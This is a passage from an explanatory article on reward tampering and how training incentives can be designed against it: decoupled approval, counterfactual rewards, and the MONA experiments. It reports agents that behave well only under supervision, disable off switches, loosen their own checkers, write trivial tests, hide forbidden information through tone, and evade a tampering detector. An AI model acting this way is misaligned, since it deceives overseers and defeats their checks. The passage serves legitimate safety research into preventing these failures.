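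The change-ignoring agent starts the move expecting a reward of 1.6 and gets 0.8. A change-considering agent predicts this problem, but may avoid it in a way the developers would like even less. Suppose it can keep its weights unchanged by hiding the episode from the training log, which lowers its reward by 0.05. It can then finish the move and earn 1.55, more than it would get from the refactor.

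Developers can avoid both outcomes with a better comparison case. They could compute the second reward using a forecast of the updated weights that does not depend on what the agent does in the first episode. The move would then be worth 0.8 and the refactor 1.5, so the agent would choose the refactor. The agent would gain nothing by hiding the episode, because the forecast includes the update either way.

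### Which learning algorithms ignore changes

The learning algorithm, rather than the developers, may determine whether an agent considers or ignores changes. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied what happens when something alters an agent's action after its policy selects it and before it affects the world. For example, a supervisor might override a dangerous move, or a damaged motor might respond wrongly.

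Three of the algorithms they compared keep a running estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward that follows action *a* in state *s*. After each step they move this estimate towards

$$r + \gamma\,Q(s',a'),$$

where *r* is the reward just received, γ discounts later rewards, *s′* is the next state and *a′* is a next action. They differ in how they pick *a′*:

- Q-learning uses whichever action has the highest estimate.
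- Virtual Sarsa draws an action from the agent's own policy, even if something else will replace it.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the action that was really carried out, including any modification.

The fourth algorithm, an evolution strategy, has no such estimates. It tries out variants of the whole policy and favours those that collect more reward.

Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the policy that would be best if nobody modified any actions, as long as training keeps visiting every combination of state and action. Empirical Sarsa, which doesn't always converge, accounts for modifications at later steps but not at the current one. Direct reward maximisation, which evolution strategies approximate, accounts for all modifications.

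One of their experiments tested the algorithms with a supervisor. The agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and whether to complete it honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. The reward for honest work is 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw adds 1 in either case. If the agent chooses reality, the supervisor first runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task, with a penalty of 3.

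| Algorithm | Where it chooses to work | In simulation | In reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, and the supervisor aborts |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, and the supervisor aborts |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Works honestly | Exploits |

Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. The evolution strategy earned the most reward by behaving well only where the supervisor was looking. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa did worst, but Langlois and Everitt call them arguably preferable because their failures make the flaw in the reward obvious.

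The same blindness is harmful in other settings. In another grid world, a supervisor may stop the agent unless it first disables its off switch. Agents trained with Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, but when they could drink whisky that made most of their later moves random, they drank it. Agents trained with Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the switch.

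These results don't transfer directly to language models, which developers mostly train with policy-gradient methods. These methods raise the probability of an action according to the reward that follows it. Langlois and Everitt tested one such method, REINFORCE, in a small extra experiment. They report that it behaves differently from all the other algorithms they tested, and leave a precise account to future work. A training update also replaces the whole later policy, whereas most of the modifications they studied replace single actions.

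### Writing the indifference into the reward

Hudson doesn't rely on an algorithm's blind spots. The agent may know perfectly well that an update is coming, and its reward gives it a reason to accept. The construction first lets the agent refuse any update at no cost, so that it never pays to prevent an update by more expensive means. It then rewards each action according to the return that the original goal would predict if the agent refused, whether or not it actually refuses, and adds a small bonus δ for accepting:

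$$R_C(s,a_i) = Q(s,a_0) + \delta\cdot\mathbb{1}[i=1].$$

Here $a_0$ is the action combined with refusal and $a_1$ is the same action combined with acceptance. The agent maximises only this immediate quantity.

In the shutdown example, suppose reaching the target is worth 1, a shutdown request arrives half the time, and the detour to the button reduces the reward by 0.1. Under the original goal, walking straight to the target is worth 1 if the agent refuses the request and 0.5 if it accepts, while pressing the button first is worth 0.9. With a bonus of 0.01, walking straight there and accepting is worth 1.01, while pressing the button and accepting is worth 0.91, so the agent takes the direct route and lets people shut it down.

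Hudson proves that this works for any goal that doesn't place value on which goal the agent has, a condition much like the state-based assumption. Up to the first update request, the agent also performs as well as it would under the original goal, provided that the consequences of its actions don't depend on which of the two goals it has. Any method of preventing updates that has no downside at all for the agent remains as attractive as before, so developers have to give interference at least a slight downside.

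The agent still makes the same planning mistake as the change-ignoring agent. It values actions as if it would refuse the update, so it would start the database move with a predicted value of 1.6, accept the update, and end up with 0.8.

### Learning a reward function without steering it

An agent that ignores updates to its reward function can't prepare for them. An agent that is uncertain what its user wants would do better to expect to learn more and avoid drastic actions until it does. But an agent that expects to learn may try to influence what it learns.

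*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. The reward is 10 for banking and 1 for medicine. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses a reward function by choosing whom to ask. The paper calls such a learning process riggable, meaning that the agent's policy changes the reward function it can expect to end up with.

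A learning process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not alter. For example, suppose a child's reward function is set by asking one parent for an opinion. If the child knows that the parents agree but not what they think, asking will reveal their opinion, but choosing which parent to ask won't change the answer.

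Making a process unriggable isn't enough to remove an agent's incentive to influence its reward function. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. The process is unriggable because a white win and a black win are still equally likely to be the outcome that is rewarded. But the agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

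Armstrong and colleagues trained agents in a grid world version of the career problem, where each step reduces the reward by 0.1 and the mother's answer counts as correct. When both parents would say "doctor", the riggable agent learned not to ask. Without an answer it gave each career equal weight, so it went straight for the money. Its reward under that weighting was 4.9, although its correct reward was −0.1. When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent walked to the mother to get an answer it could already predict. It earned 9.5 this way, but would have earned 9.9 by going directly to the money.

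One way to make learning uninfluenceable is to treat the user's actions as evidence about a fixed, unknown reward function. Everitt and colleagues call this direct learning. In the rocks-and-diamonds world, a direct learner that trusts the user goes to them as soon as possible and then collects diamonds. If the grid also contained an unreliable source of instructions, the agent would ignore it.

The weak point of a direct learner is its model of how the user's behaviour relates to what the user wants. The agent never observes the intended reward, so it can't learn this relation from data, and developers have to specify it. If they get it wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative. Developers can also easily build a change-ignoring agent by mistake, if they program the agent to form a best guess from the data so far and plan with that. A direct learner has to take into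 account what it would learn under each plan.

The other way is to use a counterfactual reward function. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward written in an envelope an hour ago can't influence its goal. If the instruction refers to what the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write the note itself. The agent again can't influence its goal if the instruction refers to what somebody would have written had they never switched it on. It can still put its own note in the envelope, but that note is no evidence of what that person would have written.

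Everitt and colleagues use a fixed safe policy to define what would have happened. In the grid world, this policy goes to the user and stays there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can infer that the reward function would then favour diamonds, and it maximises that reward function. The agent can learn how the user makes corrections from experience, as long as corrections work the same way in the real and hypothetical cases.

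But the agent may ignore a real correction that the safe policy would not have prompted. Suppose the coding agent's database move breaks the payment system, and the developers respond by adding a penalty for failed payments. If the safe policy leaves the database alone, no payments fail in the hypothetical case and the developers add no penalty there, so the agent disregards the real one.

Under assumptions like the three above, neither kind of agent gains by pushing the result of learning in a preferred direction. Both can still gain by learning more or sooner. This is usually desirable, but it is also why an agent might interrogate its user. Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process people can modify while the agent is running is almost certainly riggable. To avoid this, developers would have to get the process right before running the agent, which would be difficult.

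Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest combining the approaches. The agent anticipates what it will learn about its reward function, but ignores the possibility that somebody will change the learning process. If that process causes problems, the user can replace it with one that always returns the current reward function, and the agent has no incentive to interfere.

### Deceiving an intact reward function

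None of these designs helps if the agent feeds the reward function false information instead of changing it, for example by taping a picture of a diamond over its camera lens.

Everitt and colleagues discuss Bill Hibbard's 2012 proposal to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. An agent needs accurate beliefs to predict what it will see next, so its internal model should still represent where the real diamonds are. If the agent also ignores later changes to that model, it has no incentive to corrupt the model. However, the reward function must interpret the beliefs correctly, and the observations must sometimes reveal whether the agent has done the task. Interpreting the beliefs of a large neural network is itself a hard problem.

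### Decoupled approval

All the feedback an agent receives may pass through something the agent can influence. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) keeps such feedback but changes which action the feedback trains. Its agents learn from approval, an overseer's forecast of how useful an action will be.

At each step, the agent samples two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, and the overseer scores its approval of the other, called the query. Training makes the query more or less likely according to that score. If the executed action corrupts the feedback, it affects the score of an independently sampled query.

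Suppose the overseer scores an honest fix 1 and tampering 0, and tampering adds 5 to the next score. With ordinary approval, tampering gets 5 and the honest fix gets 1, so training reinforces tampering. With decoupled approval, the overseer scores an action chosen independently of the one the agent takes. If the agent tampers half the time, tampering adds an average of 2.5 to every score, so the honest fix averages 3.5 and tampering averages 2.5, the same difference of 1 as in the overseer's original scores.

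The general argument is short. Let *D*(*s*, *k*) be the true approval for query *k* in state *s*, and let *c* be the amount that tampering adds. The expected policy-gradient update is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(D(s,k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[D(s,k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\right] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\right].$$

The last term splits into a product because the query is independent of the action that causes the corruption. The second factor is always zero because the probabilities of all queries sum to 1, so raising some must lower others. The expected update is therefore the same as without tampering.

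The proof assumes that tampering shifts the scores of all queries equally. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings because of what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the score only for queries about themselves. For example, an agent might add a rule to its checker that approves any edit to the checker. In the numbers above, if the extra 5 went only to queries about tampering and the agent tampered with probability *p*, those queries would average 5*p* against 1 for the honest fix. Training would discourage tampering if *p* were below 0.2 but reinforce it if *p* were higher. The researchers therefore suspect that decoupling may often work in practice if such actions are rare to begin with.

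The method was tested in REALab, a simulated 3D world where the distance between two blocks encodes the score the agent receives as feedback. The agent can push or carry these blocks. Its task is to collect small apples worth 1 each and then unlock a door to a large apple worth 10. An episode counted as tampering if the score the agent observed ever differed from the true score by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
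|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback out of the agent's reach | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from approval itself, because an agent that seeks only immediate approval gains nothing by setting up later chances to tamper. Such agents still tampered when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering, and with policy gradients it reduced tampering to the rate of an agent with no reason to tamper.

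In tests on a separate standard agent, the detector caught every episode of tampering. But an agent that trained against the detector learned to nudge each block a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

The experiment favored approval in one respect, because the scores came from a network that the researchers had trained on secure, true rewards. A human overseer would be slower and less accurate, and would have to judge actions that the agent never carries out. The platform may also give the agent too little reason to tamper. *REALab* (2020), the paper that introduced it, acknowledges that the platform's blocks are less bound up with the task than human feedback is in real life, which makes tampering less likely.

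### The proposals as path-specific objectives

Farquhar and colleagues showed that many of these proposals can be read as path-specific objectives that differ in what they protect and in their comparison case. Two of these proposals were designed for recommenders. One learns a model of a user's preferences, freezes it, and uses it to compute the reward. The other, context swapping, keeps moving each recommender to a different group of users, so it seldom benefits from having shaped users' tastes.

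| Proposal | Protected variable | Comparison case |
|---|---|---|
| Planning with the current reward function | Reward function | Its present value |
| Frozen preference model | User's preferences | The preferences as first learned |
| Counterfactual reward function | Reward function | Its value under a safe default policy |
| Decoupled approval | Feedback mechanism | A second sample from the agent's own policy |
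| Context swapping | Users' tastes | Tastes in a fixed pool of other environments |
| Taylor's ignored channel | Any chosen channel | The channel under some natural decision |

The entry for the current reward function applies only to the change-ignoring agent. A change-considering agent also scores its plans with a frozen reward function, but it still lets the actual reward function determine its later actions, so one path through the reward function remains. Direct learning has no entry because the agent already cannot influence the intended reward function, so no comparison case is needed.

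Decoupled approval breaks the rule that a comparison case shouldn't depend on the agent's current policy. This is harmless only if tampering raises every score by the same amount, as the example of the self-approving checker shows. Context swapping reuses its environments every few steps, so an agent eventually meets users it has influenced before. The incentive therefore weakens but doesn't disappear.

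Farquhar and colleagues point out that all these proposals also need the protected variable to be stable, a condition that earlier work had not acknowledged. A reward function stored in a separate, isolated program may well be stable, but the settings in the rocks-and-diamonds world are not, because an agent indifferent to them can still flip one by walking across the wrong square.

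## Limiting which later rewards an action is trained on

Path-specific objectives need a comparison case, and a good one often takes a lot of computation or is impossible to compute. Developers can avoid this calculation by training an action on only some of the rewards that follow it. For example, they can train the coding agent's first action only on the first episode's reward.

Limiting later rewards in this way can fail if another part of the training process reintroduces them. It also removes the agent's incentive to do work whose benefits come later, as when it chose the quick patch over the refactor.

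### How a selection loop brings later rewards back

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies the first difficulty. "Auto-induced distributional shift" is the paper's term for any change in a learner's inputs that its own behaviour causes. A recommender causes one by making its users' tastes more predictable, and a coding agent causes one by changing the repository it will work on next. Such a shift can be desirable. For example, a good collision alarm makes collisions rarer, which changes the data the alarm receives.

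An incentive to cause a shift is present if the shift would improve the learner's performance. The incentive is revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn to act on it, and hidden otherwise. Whether an incentive is revealed depends on the learning algorithm, so changing the algorithm can reveal a hidden incentive even if the reward stays the same.

To find out when this happens, Krueger and colleagues built environments so simple that a learner will almost certainly act on any incentive revealed to it. In one of them, an agent plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which its opponent is its own previous move:

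| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting earns 0.5 more than cooperating at the current step but lowers the reward at the next step by 1. Always cooperating averages 0 per step, while always defecting averages −0.5. The researchers set the discount factor to zero so that each update ignored later rewards. A learner that actually ignores them will defect, which counts as passing the test. Cooperation stands for any investment in later reward, including loosening a checker.

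Agents with ordinary policy-gradient training passed. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners at once and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. It also randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. The rewards and the discount factor stayed the same, but many agents now cooperated, especially in large populations with short intervals. The selection loop ranked learners by their reward at the end of each interval, and that reward depended partly on their earlier actions. A different kind of outer loop, which optimised total reward over a span of steps, also produced cooperation, but only when the span was longer than one step.

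A misleading correlation can have the same effect. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated a step ago, so cooperation tends to coincide with higher rewards without causing them. Krueger and colleagues isolated this effect using Q-learning with a discount factor of zero and no outer loop. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent mostly cooperated. Its estimate for defecting gave too much weight to steps where it had also just defected, which earned −0.5, and its estimate for cooperating gave too much weight to steps where it had also just cooperated, which earned 0. This failure required a contrived starting point, and without it the agent always learned to defect.

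The researchers found similar behaviour in a prediction task. A learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so its best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable at the next step. This adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now but reduces it later. Ordinary training kept the predictions near zero, while learners in large populations with a selection loop often accepted the higher immediate error to reduce later error.

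Developers of coding agents could easily create such a loop. Suppose they train several versions of the agent on the first reward alone, then keep whichever version scores best in the second episode. A version that left a quick patch scores 0.3 there, one that refactored the code scores 0.9, and one that loosened the checker scores 1.0. The developers would keep the version that loosened the checker, even though no update used its second-episode score. The same could happen if they used later scores to choose training settings.

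### Swapping environments between learners

Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping as a remedy. They run as many copies of the environment as there are learners, and after every step each learner moves to the next copy. If there are more copies than steps between selections, the next selection happens before any learner returns to a copy it has influenced. A learner that cooperates therefore benefits the next learner to arrive, which improves a rival's ranking instead of its own.

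In both simple tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to about its level under ordinary training. It also stopped the Q-learning agents from settling into cooperation. The main exceptions occurred in small populations with very frequent selection. With ten learners and selection after every step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Context swapping did not help in a simulated content recommender much like the one described earlier. With a selection loop, recommenders became accurate sooner, but users' tastes drifted faster and further. The mix of users also changed faster and typically ended up as a single type. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weaker learners could not exploit the incentive. Swapping had no noticeable effect on the drift, and without a selection loop it mainly made learning harder.

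Krueger and colleagues think swapping is unsuitable for this simulation because the copies diverge. All 20 copies began with the same users, but each recommender changed the users it served, so the best recommendations soon differed between copies. Repositories would diverge in the same way if coding agents worked on them for many episodes.

Another drawback of swapping is that, like counting only the first reward, it removes the coding agent's incentive to do good lasting work along with its incentive to tamper. Whoever takes over the repository inherits both the refactored code and the loosened tests, so the first agent gains nothing from either.

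### Why a smaller weight on later rewards is not enough

Some developers now want agents to act for the sake of later episodes. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents (2025)* trains language agents on their total reward over several attempts at a task. This rewards an agent for exploring in an early attempt and using what it learns in later ones. If training counted only the current attempt's reward, exploration would earn nothing for improving later attempts.

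*MAGE* (2026), a related method, has separate discount factors for rewards within an episode and rewards from later episodes. For the action at step *t* of episode *n*, the return is

$$G_{n,t} = \sum_{t'=t}^{T}\gamma_{\text{step}}^{\,t'-t}\,\tilde r_{n,t'} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N}\gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\,G_{m,0}.$$

At the end of each episode, the agent receives a reward $\tilde r$ equal to the improvement over the previous episode's score. Setting $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ to zero would remove later episodes from the return, and a small value would give them little weight.

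No value of $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ from 0 to 1 makes the refactor the coding agent's best option. With two episodes and $\gamma_{\text{step}}=1$, the return for its first action is $R_1+\gamma_{\text{traj}}(R_2-R_1)$. If $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ is 0, this equals the first reward, and the quick patch has the highest return, 0.8. If $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ is 1, it equals the second reward, and loosening the checker returns 1.0 against 0.9 for the refactor. In between, the patch is best below about 0.22 and loosening is best above it, because loosening returns more than the refactor whenever $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ is above 0. To favour the refactor, developers need a source of foresight other than the second reward.

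### Replacing later rewards with approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, take that foresight from an overseer. The paper comes from Google DeepMind, and Sebastian Farquhar also led the 2022 work on path-specific objectives. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an action on its own reward plus everything that follows:

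$$r(s_i,a_i)+\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\right].$$

MONA replaces the sum of later rewards with the overseer's approval. In each state $s_i$, the agent learns to choose

$$\pi(s_i)=\operatorname{argmax}_{a}\left(r^I(s_i,a)+r^A(s_i,a)\right),$$

where $r^I$ is the reward for the step itself and $r^A$ is the approval. The overseer must not base the approval on what the action later turns out to achieve. Developers can implement this by splitting each recorded episode into single steps, adding the approval to each step's reward, and then running the usual policy-gradient update.

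David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, told the podcaster Daniel Filan (2025) that its ingredients are not new. In 2014 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had proposed training agents on approval, and decoupled approval uses a similar idea. Lindner added that chatbot training based on human ratings already resembles MONA, since it usually optimises one response at a time. The difference between MONA and ordinary training matters for agents that take many steps. Developers often give such agents feedback on each step (process supervision) but still train each action on the sum of all the later feedback, so an early step can earn credit for making later steps easier to exploit.

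### What the incentive theorem covers

MONA's theorem about incentives uses the graphical test for control incentives. Action $a_i$ leads to state $s_{i+1}$. An ordinary agent can have a control incentive on that state and on every later state and reward. A MONA agent can have one on $s_{i+1}$ and on the step's own reward and approval, but not on any later state or reward.

The proof is short. The graph contains the paths $a_i \to s_{i+1}\to r^I_i$ and $a_i \to s_{i+1}\to r^A_i$, so incentives on those variables are possible. Later rewards are not utility nodes for this decision and don't lead to any, so no path runs through a later state or reward to a utility node. The paper's indexing can be confusing because its theorem uses $s_i$ for the state that follows the action, while its formulas use $s_i$ for the state in which the agent acts, which the action cannot influence.

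Because approval is itself a utility node, the agent may gain by making its action look better to the overseer than it is. The theorem is also about what training rewards, so it doesn't establish whether a model trained this way ends up with only short-term goals.

For the coding agent, we can treat each episode as one step. Suppose the overseer expects the refactor to raise the second grade by 0.6 and sees no lasting value in the other options. MONA then scores the actions as follows:

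| Action in episode 1 | Own reward | Approval | Total | Total with a misled overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Quick patch | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Lasting refactor | 0.6 | 0.6 | **1.2** | 1.2 |
| Loosen the checker | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | **1.3** |

If the overseer's approvals are sound, the refactor has the highest total. Each action's total is exactly 0.3 higher than its path-specific value, so the ranking and margins are the same as before, but they now come from the overseer's judgement instead of a comparison run.

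In the last column, the overseer mistakenly gives loosening the checker an approval of 0.7, and that action scores highest. The overseer could reach that number by correctly forecasting that the edit raises the second reward from 0.3 to 1.0, but failing to ask why the grade would rise. MONA removes the path through the later reward but not the path through the overseer's beliefs about the action.

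Smaller errors do no harm here. Loosening ranks first only if its approval exceeds 0.6, and the refactor still ranks above the patch as long as the overseer values the refactor at more than 0.2.

### An agent that writes its own tests

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, giving both methods the same rewards and approvals. The only difference was that ordinary reinforcement learning also counted rewards from later steps towards earlier ones.

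The first experiment resembles the coding example because the agent writes its own checker. The agent, a language model called Gemini 1.5 Flash, worked on simple Python problems in two steps. In step 1 it wrote ten tests for a problem, and a second model scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not how much of the problem they covered. In step 2 the agent wrote a solution. Its reward for the solution was the share of its own tests that the solution passed, minus a small penalty for long code. The researchers also told the agent to act as a bad programmer, because otherwise it was too good at these problems for training to improve it.

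After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing trivial tests, typically the same one ten times. For a problem that asked for a sorted list, it tested only a list that was already in order, then submitted code that returned its input unchanged. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on the researchers' held-out tests. The MONA agent earned less of this reward but did better on those tests. Both agents tried multi-step tricks during training, but only ordinary training reinforced them.

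The MONA agent's good tests may be partly due to the model that graded them. A trivial test can be valid and correct, so a grader that checked only for those qualities would score it as highly as a thorough one, and MONA would give the agent no incentive to write one rather than the other. When Filan raised this, Lindner replied that the grading model probably also gave thorough tests higher scores, as a person would. The team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. However, both agents had the same grader, so its scoring can't explain why only one of them learned to write trivial tests.

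MONA does not prevent tricks that the agent can complete within a single step. In step 2, for example, the agent can write code that recognises each test input and returns the expected answer. Lindner said that this sometimes happened and that the penalty for long code was meant to prevent it.

### An agent that passes on forbidden information

The second experiment used artificial loan applications in which the applicant's nationality always predicted the correct decision, while comparing income with expenses predicted it 70% of the time. In step 1, the agent summarised an application, and a monitor penalised any hint of nationality. In step 2, the agent saw only its own summary and decided whether to grant the loan, receiving a reward of 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one. Without using nationality, it could average a reward of at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

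The ordinary agent scored well above this limit, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The researchers then changed the nationality in each application but kept everything else the same, including the correct answer. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply, so its decisions depended on nationality. The MONA agent scored about 0.4 both before and after the change.

The ordinary agent conveyed nationality through the tone of its summaries. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the application described her as Welsh, the agent wrote that she had a very low debt-to-income ratio. When it described her as English, the agent warned that she had very little disposable income. In *Optimization around Control*, a talk about the experiment, Farquhar points out that even a human reviewer would struggle to notice this without comparing the two summaries.

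The monitor does not seem to have caused the concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentioning nationality instead of penalizing it, and the ordinary agent still conveyed it through tone. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. The experiment is therefore better evidence that later rewards can teach an agent to pass on hidden information than that monitoring causes it to conceal that information.

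The MONA agent received no reward for making its summaries useful to the later decision. Lindner suggested that it still made good decisions because the applications were short enough for a summary to repeat most of their content. With longer documents, the overseer might have to approve of useful summaries as well as penalise forbidden ones.

### An agent that blocks a camera

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per move. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole.

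The researchers set the approval to the later reward that a well-behaved policy would expect, sometimes with random noise added. They also varied the horizon, meaning the number of steps whose rewards count towards an action. With exact approval and a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in a single box. Longer horizons made it more likely to block the camera. When the approval was noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably, but the researchers could still find a horizon at which it did so without blocking the camera.

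To test whether MONA worked only by keeping the agent from discovering the trick, the researchers started with a neural network that always blocked the camera. MONA stopped it from doing so in about as many training steps as a new network needed to learn the intended behaviour. When the researchers made the camera harder to block, so that the trick took more moves, longer horizons became safe. Developers of real agents won't usually know how many moves the shortest harmful trick takes.

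Another experiment, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, gave no clear result. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at low prices. The agents tried various ways of coordinating, including opening bids that encoded how much they could pay, but then went back to competing, so there was no collusion for MONA to prevent.

Lindner acknowledged to Filan that realistic demonstrations were still missing. When the project began, language-model agents were too weak to explore sensible strategies in the more complex environments the team first tried. The experiments show that confining rewards to single steps can prevent tricks that ordinary training teaches, but not how much useful ability a capable agent would lose over a long task.

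### Approval that depends on outcomes

An overseer's forecast may be wrong, so developers might prefer to measure how useful an action is. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues tried this in the loan experiment. After the agent wrote a summary, a frozen model made the loan decision, and the score for that decision served as approval for the summary. The agent had no reason to coordinate with its own later step, but the hacking returned, and the agent learned to convey nationality through a tone that the frozen model responded to.

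The coding agent would have the same incentive if a frozen copy attempted the second task after each of its actions. With the checker loosened, the copy would score 1.0 instead of 0.3, so loosening would earn an approval of 0.7, more than any other action. Developers could fix this by restoring the original tests before the copy's attempt. They can't do the same in the loan experiment, because the next step has to read the summary that contains the hidden information.

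Farquhar, Varma and colleagues describe a spectrum of ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

| Source of approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts whether the action would help them finish the task themselves | Rules out good plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | The agent can still mislead the overseer |
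| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team, makes the forecast | It may foresee a high reward without reporting that the agent will get it improperly |
| The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality | The agent can steer the overseer into completing a trick |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Only tricks that depend on something the simulator lacks go unrewarded |
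| The agent finishes the task in reality | Training is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

Their main experiments used the second source, which they expect to be the right choice in many cases. People can often recognise a good plan that they could not have produced or carried out.

Better foresight does not always make approval safer. Filan pointed out that an overseer who doesn't foresee the high reward from a trick has no reason to approve of it, and one who foresees both will disapprove. The dangerous overseer foresees the reward but not the trick, like the one who gave the loosened checker 0.7. Lindner accepted this but found it hard to think of realistic cases, apart from forecasts by a prediction market. Filan suggested that an agent might hand its work to another optimiser, such as a program or a company. The overseer could then be confident that the work would meet its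 target without being able to tell how.

Two of the paper's theorems show how capable a MONA agent could be. If the approval equals the later reward that an optimal policy would expect, the MONA agent also behaves optimally. If it equals the later reward that a human expert would expect, the agent does at least as well as the expert, because at each step it picks the best action on the assumption that the expert will take over afterwards. Both theorems measure success by the environment's reward, so if an agent can tamper with that reward, "optimal" approval includes the reward gained by tampering. Approval for loosening the checker would then be 1.0, giving a total of 1.6 and making loosening the best action again, as under ordinary training.

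### Approval from a learned model

Overseers can't judge every step of a long training run by hand, so in practice a model would have to learn to give the approval. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) made a first attempt to test learned approval. Heath took the baseline figures from data that MONA's developers had released and did not retrain the agents. The third row of the table shows Heath's own best run with learned approval.

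| Training | Blocked the camera and hacked | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

Heath trained two simple classifiers on sample runs. One predicted how likely an action was to lead to the intended behaviour, and the other predicted how likely it was to lead to hacking. Heath used the difference between the two predictions as approval.

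The absence of hacking in this run is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. As Heath notes, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath tried most configurations only once. Longer training might have taught the agent the task or brought the hacking back.

### Choosing the step size and deciding when to use MONA

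MONA's protection also depends on how much an agent can do in one step. In the coding example, a whole episode can count as one step only because the edited tests take effect after the first grading.

Lindner advises using the longest step in which the agent could neither cause catastrophic harm nor set up a plan that people couldn't reverse. For example, an overseer might judge a research agent's approach after an hour of work, instead of judging the result after a day. Shorter steps give the agent less room for tricks, but they require more judgements and make the agent more dependent on the overseer's foresight.

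That dependence can limit what an agent learns. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo surprised experts with a move, now known as move 37, that looked like a mistake but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues think such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because no human overseer would have foreseen its value. Filan was less sure, since strong players took the move seriously once they saw it. He suggested training a Go program with approval based on a good amateur's judgement, to measure how far it could surpass its overseer.

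MONA's developers do not recommend it for current systems. They think it is probably unnecessary while people can still detect reward hacking and correct it before it does serious harm, and they advise better monitoring first. They gave this advice in 2025 and expect detection and correction to become harder as agents become more capable. They make an exception for safety properties where even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable. In such cases, ordinary training against an imperfect monitor could backfire, as it did with the tampering detector in REALab.

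## Drawing the graph for an open-ended agent task

The researchers who built the ice-cream world knew its graph, but an agent with its own computer, a set of tools and weeks to work can affect things its developers never thought to list. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that defining the variables is difficult "where it is unclear how to carve up reality".

Their definitions still suggest a procedure for drawing the graph. Suppose the coding agent now has three weeks to refactor a payment service, in a repository it shares with other people and other agents. It can run commands, install software, browse the web, keep notes in a memory folder and post in the team's issue tracker. Each week is one episode and ends with a grade and a training update.

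### From a list of files to a graph

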